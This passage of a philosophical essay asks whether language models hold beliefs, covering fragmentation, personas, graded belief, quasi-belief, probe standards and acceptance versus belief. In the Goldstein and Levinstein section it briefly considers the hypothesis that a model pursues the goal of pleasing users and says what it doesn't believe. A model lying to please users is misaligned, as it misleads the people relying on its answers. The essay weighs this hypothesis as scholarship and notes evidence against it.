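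The main objection to attributing fragmented beliefs is that it is too easy, because we could fit any jumble of answers with a table that has one row per question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about a house and often contradicts itself. The fragments explain something if two coherent pictures of the house account for all 100 answers and we can tell which picture will guide the next answer. A table that needs 100 rows only repeats the answers. For GPT-4o, we would want to know whether its mistakes in writing, completing and editing verse all fit one mistaken idea of the rhyme scheme, but we can't tell from Mancoridis and colleagues' results.

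The unmoved system also differs from Lewis, whose fragments of belief merged as soon as he compared them. The system has compared its two answers and kept both, so it gets none of the benefit that Egan describes. We can describe its state as fragmentation, but that doesn't explain why the state lasts.

### Whose beliefs are they?

Lewis's fragments all belonged to one believer, but we could instead treat a language model as producing several. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), suggest that each session with a model might produce a separate agent. On this view, if you ask a model for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, the agent playing chess wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. As with Wilder's personas, contradictions between conversations would then not make any one agent incoherent. The network would shape the beliefs of all these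 agents without itself holding the contradictory beliefs.

This can't help the unmoved system, which gives both answers in one conversation. We might attribute the answers to different personas, one who says the key is in the drawer and another who says the drawer is empty. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended in 2023 treating chatbots as playing roles, which would let us talk about a character's beliefs as we talk about Hamlet's.

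Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), doubts that role-play fully explains chatbot behaviour. We can predict what an actor's character will do because the actor has real beliefs and intentions, including beliefs about the character. If nothing behind a chatbot's persona has real beliefs or intentions, it is unclear why we can predict the persona's behaviour in the same way. Early models were perhaps like the Surrealists' game of "exquisite corpse", in which each player adds to a picture after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result makes some sense although nobody planned it. But Shevlin thinks this comparison fails for current assistants, which keep a consistent character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents.

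His argument gives us some reason to look for real attitudes behind the role, but those attitudes might not be about the key. An actor who says "the drawer is empty" may only believe that her character would say so. Similarly, GPT-5.2's doubts about the Moon landing, when it had instructions to be friendly, may have belonged to a character.

It seems best to attribute a belief according to where the information is available. What a user says about her key is available only in her conversation, which is why it made sense to attribute the belief about it to the copy of the model there. Every conversation can draw on the fact that Paris is in France, so there is a better case for attributing that belief to the network. A persona should be given beliefs of its own only if treating it as a believer predicts something that we couldn't predict from the conversation as a whole.

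### Part of the way to believing

Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions we expect of someone who believes it, including dispositions to say, do, feel and conclude certain things. When a person has only some of these dispositions, there may be no straightforward answer to whether she believes it.

Schwitzgebel's best-known example, from 2010, is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence. She argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is more surprised when one of them says something clever than when other students do. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be misleading to say simply that Juliet believes in equal intelligence or that she doesn't. If she noticed her reactions and still couldn't change them, she would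 be in much the same position as a system that recognises norms of coherence but does not act on them.

Being in between is different from being unsure, because someone who thinks a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads can have every disposition that goes with that opinion. But uncertainty might still explain the drawer case. Suppose a system agrees with any claim it thinks at least 50% likely, and it gives exactly 50% to each of "the key is in the drawer" and "the drawer is empty". It will agree with both, though its credences are coherent. The fault would then be in its rule for when to agree. If it agreed only with claims it thought *more* than 50% likely, coherent credences could never lead it to agree with both.

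Shevlin applies the idea of graded belief to language models, which he thinks may be "minimal cognitive agents" with beliefs and desires but perhaps few other mental states. He proposes rating a state on several scales, such as how well it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other thoughts, and how much feeling it carries. He takes this from another paper by Egan, who suggests that delusions such as Capgras may be halfway between believing and imagining. A belief that a model picks up from a user might combine very freely with other thoughts but carry no feeling and vanish when the conversation ends.

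Whether such a state counts as a belief may depend on what we want to study. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell, which respond electrically in opposite directions. A biologist who studies vertebrate vision will include the vertebrate cell in her account of what vision is, while one who studies vision in all animals will leave it out. Similarly, Shevlin thinks models probably lack some features of human belief but might share with us a more general kind of state that is worth studying.

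This may apply to too many systems. People predict a chess computer's moves by saying it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. Shevlin replies that the computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, whereas a model's cover almost everything people write about and can guide what it does in the world.

That reply works against the chess computer but doesn't help with the unmoved system, which may know about many things and have only one serious defect. Suppose we score its belief about the key from 0 to 10 on four scales, and it gets 9 on three of them and 0 for readiness to revise. Its average of 6.75 looks high enough for belief, but for Helton the zero is enough to rule belief out. The scales record the defect, but we can't use them to determine whether readiness to revise is a constitutive condition on belief or just one virtue among several.

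### Quasi-belief

A system has what David Chalmers calls a *quasi-belief* that the key is in the drawer if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes so. Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs, which might require consciousness or something else that we can't determine from behaviour. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), he has also called for research on "generalized propositional attitudes", which leave out whatever is peculiar to human belief and desire.

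Chalmers argues that inconsistent models can still be interpreted in this sense, because interpretation needs only a core of consistency. The unmoved system could answer inconsistently about one drawer and still have quasi-beliefs about nearly everything else. It would also have a quasi-belief that its two answers conflict if it said so however we phrased the question and didn't say so about compatible answers. Whether it has a quasi-belief that the key is in the drawer depends on the best interpretation of everything it does, as it did for Davidson and Lewis.

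The obvious objection to Chalmers is that whether a model has quasi-beliefs is an easier question than whether it has beliefs. An interpretationist can't raise this objection, because she thinks any state that plays the interpretive role of belief is a belief. Her opponents have to say what else a belief needs. If they say consciousness, the difference between recognising a norm and acting on it no longer decides whether a system has beliefs, since a system could do both without being conscious. If they say a readiness to revise, we are back to the original disagreement about whether a system that recognises norms of coherence must also act on them to have beliefs. The term "quasi-belief" is useful because it separates the dispute about consciousness from the dispute about revision, even though it settles neither.

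### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network. Bets like Ana's can reveal a person's credences, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number in the network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal mark that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. They propose four standards for counting such marks as belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree:

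- *Accuracy.* The marks should mostly be right about things we would expect the model to know, since true beliefs are supposed to explain its success.
- *Coherence.* The marks should be consistent, should survive rewording, and should extend to combinations of sentences.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading the marks should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the marks, in the way that it would rely on beliefs, when it works out what to say.

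No single standard is enough to identify beliefs inside a network. Researchers often look for marks of belief with a *probe*, a small separate program used to predict from the network's activity whether a sentence is true. One team's probes were right more than 80% of the time about common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that goes along with truth in simple sentences. Another team searched for marks that were coherent, but this could also pick out what most Westerners believe, which is fairly coherent but isn't the same as what the model believes.

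Researchers can test whether a model uses its mark of a claim as true or false by changing the mark and seeing how the model responds. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers switch its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was relying on that mark.

Suppose the unmoved system is a language model, and researchers find that it marks three sentences as true: "the key is in the drawer", "the drawer is empty" and "these can't both be true".

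| Standard | Its two answers about the drawer | Its admission that they clash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least one is wrong, which hardly matters if it is right about most other things | Right |
| Coherence | Each may fit its other beliefs, but they don't fit each other | Makes the clash explicit |
| Uniformity | Unknown until researchers look at other subjects | Unknown for the same reason |
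| Use | Each guides the reply to one question | Seems to guide only what it says about the clash |

Recognition makes the system a little more accurate, because the blind system would mark the third sentence as false. It does not make the system more coherent, because the unmoved system still marks each answer as true and their combination, "the key is in the drawer and the drawer is empty", as false. The marks are also incoherent if they come in degrees. If the system gives 0.7 to the key being in the drawer and 0.5 to the drawer being empty, the laws of probability require at least 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2 for the combination, but the system gives it 0.

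Researchers could test whether the system uses its admission that its answers conflict by switching the admission's mark to false. If this changes only what the system says about the conflict, the admission is the least belief-like of the three. Worsnip's definition implies that a system with no disposition to revise lacks at least one of these beliefs, but it doesn't identify which one. This result would suggest that it is the admission, and that the system barely believes its answers conflict even though it says they do.

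Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how well a system must meet their standards to count as having beliefs, so we can't use those standards to decide whether this system has beliefs overall. Their uniformity standard is also partly a matter of convenience. They accept that a model might track the truth in many different ways that no single method could read, and that it would then have beliefs in some sense. They also don't require beliefs to be stable over time, a standard on which the unmoved system would do well because it never changes its answers.

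### Representations without a settled plan

Goldstein and Levinstein separate two things that nearly every theory of belief requires: internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. They consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for a representation: it should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and come from a process of selection such as evolution or training.

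One of Millière and Buckner's main examples is a small network that learnt to play the board game Othello only from lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". Researchers could use probes to read from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. Every game begins with one of four moves, and the network played just as well after an opening that researchers had left out of its training, so it hadn't merely memorised games. When researchers altered the network's internal record of a square, its next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. But Millière and Buckner also report later work suggesting that the network relies on many local rules, some of which conflict.

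The evidence about action is less clear. GPT-3.5 tended to make more generous offers in a bargaining game after it had played the person who accepts or rejects them. Coding agents, which are models with access to files and other tools, break a large task into parts, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what an agent wants and believes about the code. However, the user sets the agent's goal, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and their training may have given them a patchwork of habits that depend on how someone words a request.

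Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. They consider two replies. The first is that each session is a separate agent, but this doesn't explain clashes within a session. The second is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe, in which case its shifting answers would be evidence of lying. Shapira and colleagues tested four models with the answer hidden from the user, and their results count against this second explanation, at least for those models.

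Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive, and want researchers to test whether a model's plans survive changes in its instructions. Their distinction between representing something and being disposed to act on it suggests that a system that recognises norms of coherence but does not act on them might represent a clash accurately and have no disposition to resolve it. On their account, that representation would not amount to a belief.

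### Why a probe is not enough

Friedman and Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a network can identify beliefs unless researchers also study how the system behaves in many settings. Their main example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it, which Michael Bratman described in 1992. A barrister may accept for a trial that her client is honest, and build her whole case on it, without trusting him enough to lend him her car. What she accepts is fairly coherent and guides her actions in court, so it could meet much the same standards as a belief.

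A researcher whose probe finds a mark for "true" can't tell which of these it has found. Friedman and Duede say that we tell them apart in people by changing the situation. A belief should stay the same across settings and respond to evidence, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. The unmoved system might believe that the key is in the drawer and merely accept that the drawer is empty, perhaps because its instructions include an old inventory. If so, it should stop relying on the inventory when a mistake would have serious consequences, even without new evidence. Friedman and Duede similarly point out that if beliefs are fragmented, so that different settings bring out different ones, a researcher who looks in only one setting will miss some of them.

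Friedman and Duede recommend *severe tests*, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. Suppose the unmoved system has to fetch the key, and there are ten places to look. If its answer had no influence on where it looked and it chose at random, the chance that it would start with the drawer in all three of three independent searches would be one in a thousand (0.1³). Three successes would therefore be good evidence that "in the drawer" is more than a phrase it repeats. They wouldn't show that it relies on the same claim elsewhere, and Friedman and Duede accept that such conclusions will be limited to the settings researchers have tested.

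Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that their standard of use already covers behaviour, since applying it involves checking what a model does after someone changes a mark. This is fair, but the change has to be tried in enough different situations to separate belief from acceptance. Behaviour also provides more evidence now than it did in 2024, when they wrote that models don't engage in long-term planning. A coding agent makes many decisions, which give an interpreter much more evidence than a single answer does.

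Friedman and Duede are willing to set aside the question of belief. They cite an experiment in which models gave their opinion on banning single-use plastics and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about such topics, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This is useful to know for anyone who uses a model, whether or not it believes anything about plastics. But deciding whether a system that recognises norms of coherence without acting on them has beliefs still requires a theory of belief to interpret the results.

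### Irrational or not rational at all

Anthropologists have described people who see a contradiction and don't try to resolve it. E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported in 1937 that the Azande of central Africa thought a man inherited witchcraft from his father. It seemed to follow that if one man was a witch, so were all the men of his clan. Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Azande saw the sense of this argument but didn't accept its conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch replied in 1964 that Europeans who pressed the point had misunderstood what the Azande were doing. He argued that the Azande used these ideas to deal with misfortune and had no interest in a complete theory of who was a witch.

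In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen recommend pragmatic and pluralist approaches from the social sciences for language models that seem irrational. These approaches let us choose an explanation by what it helps us understand or predict, and use different kinds of explanation for different behaviour.

There are three possible explanations for the unmoved system. We may have misunderstood it, as Winch thought Europeans had misunderstood the Azande. If it is reading out what two different files say about the drawer, its answers don't express conflicting beliefs. If it isn't, and it usually drops an answer when someone shows it a conflict, we can call its failure over the drawer irrational, because it does respond to reasons in other cases. But if no argument or evidence affects its answer about the key, while changing "drawer" to "desk drawer" reverses it, we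 would predict its answers better from the wording of the question than from any beliefs it might have, and calling it irrational would add nothing to the explanation.

What we attribute to a system can differ from one behaviour to another. When a language model miscounts the letters in a word, it may be because the model receives text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. But when the same model defends a bad argument about tax, we may be able to understand the mistake only by asking what it took the rules to be.
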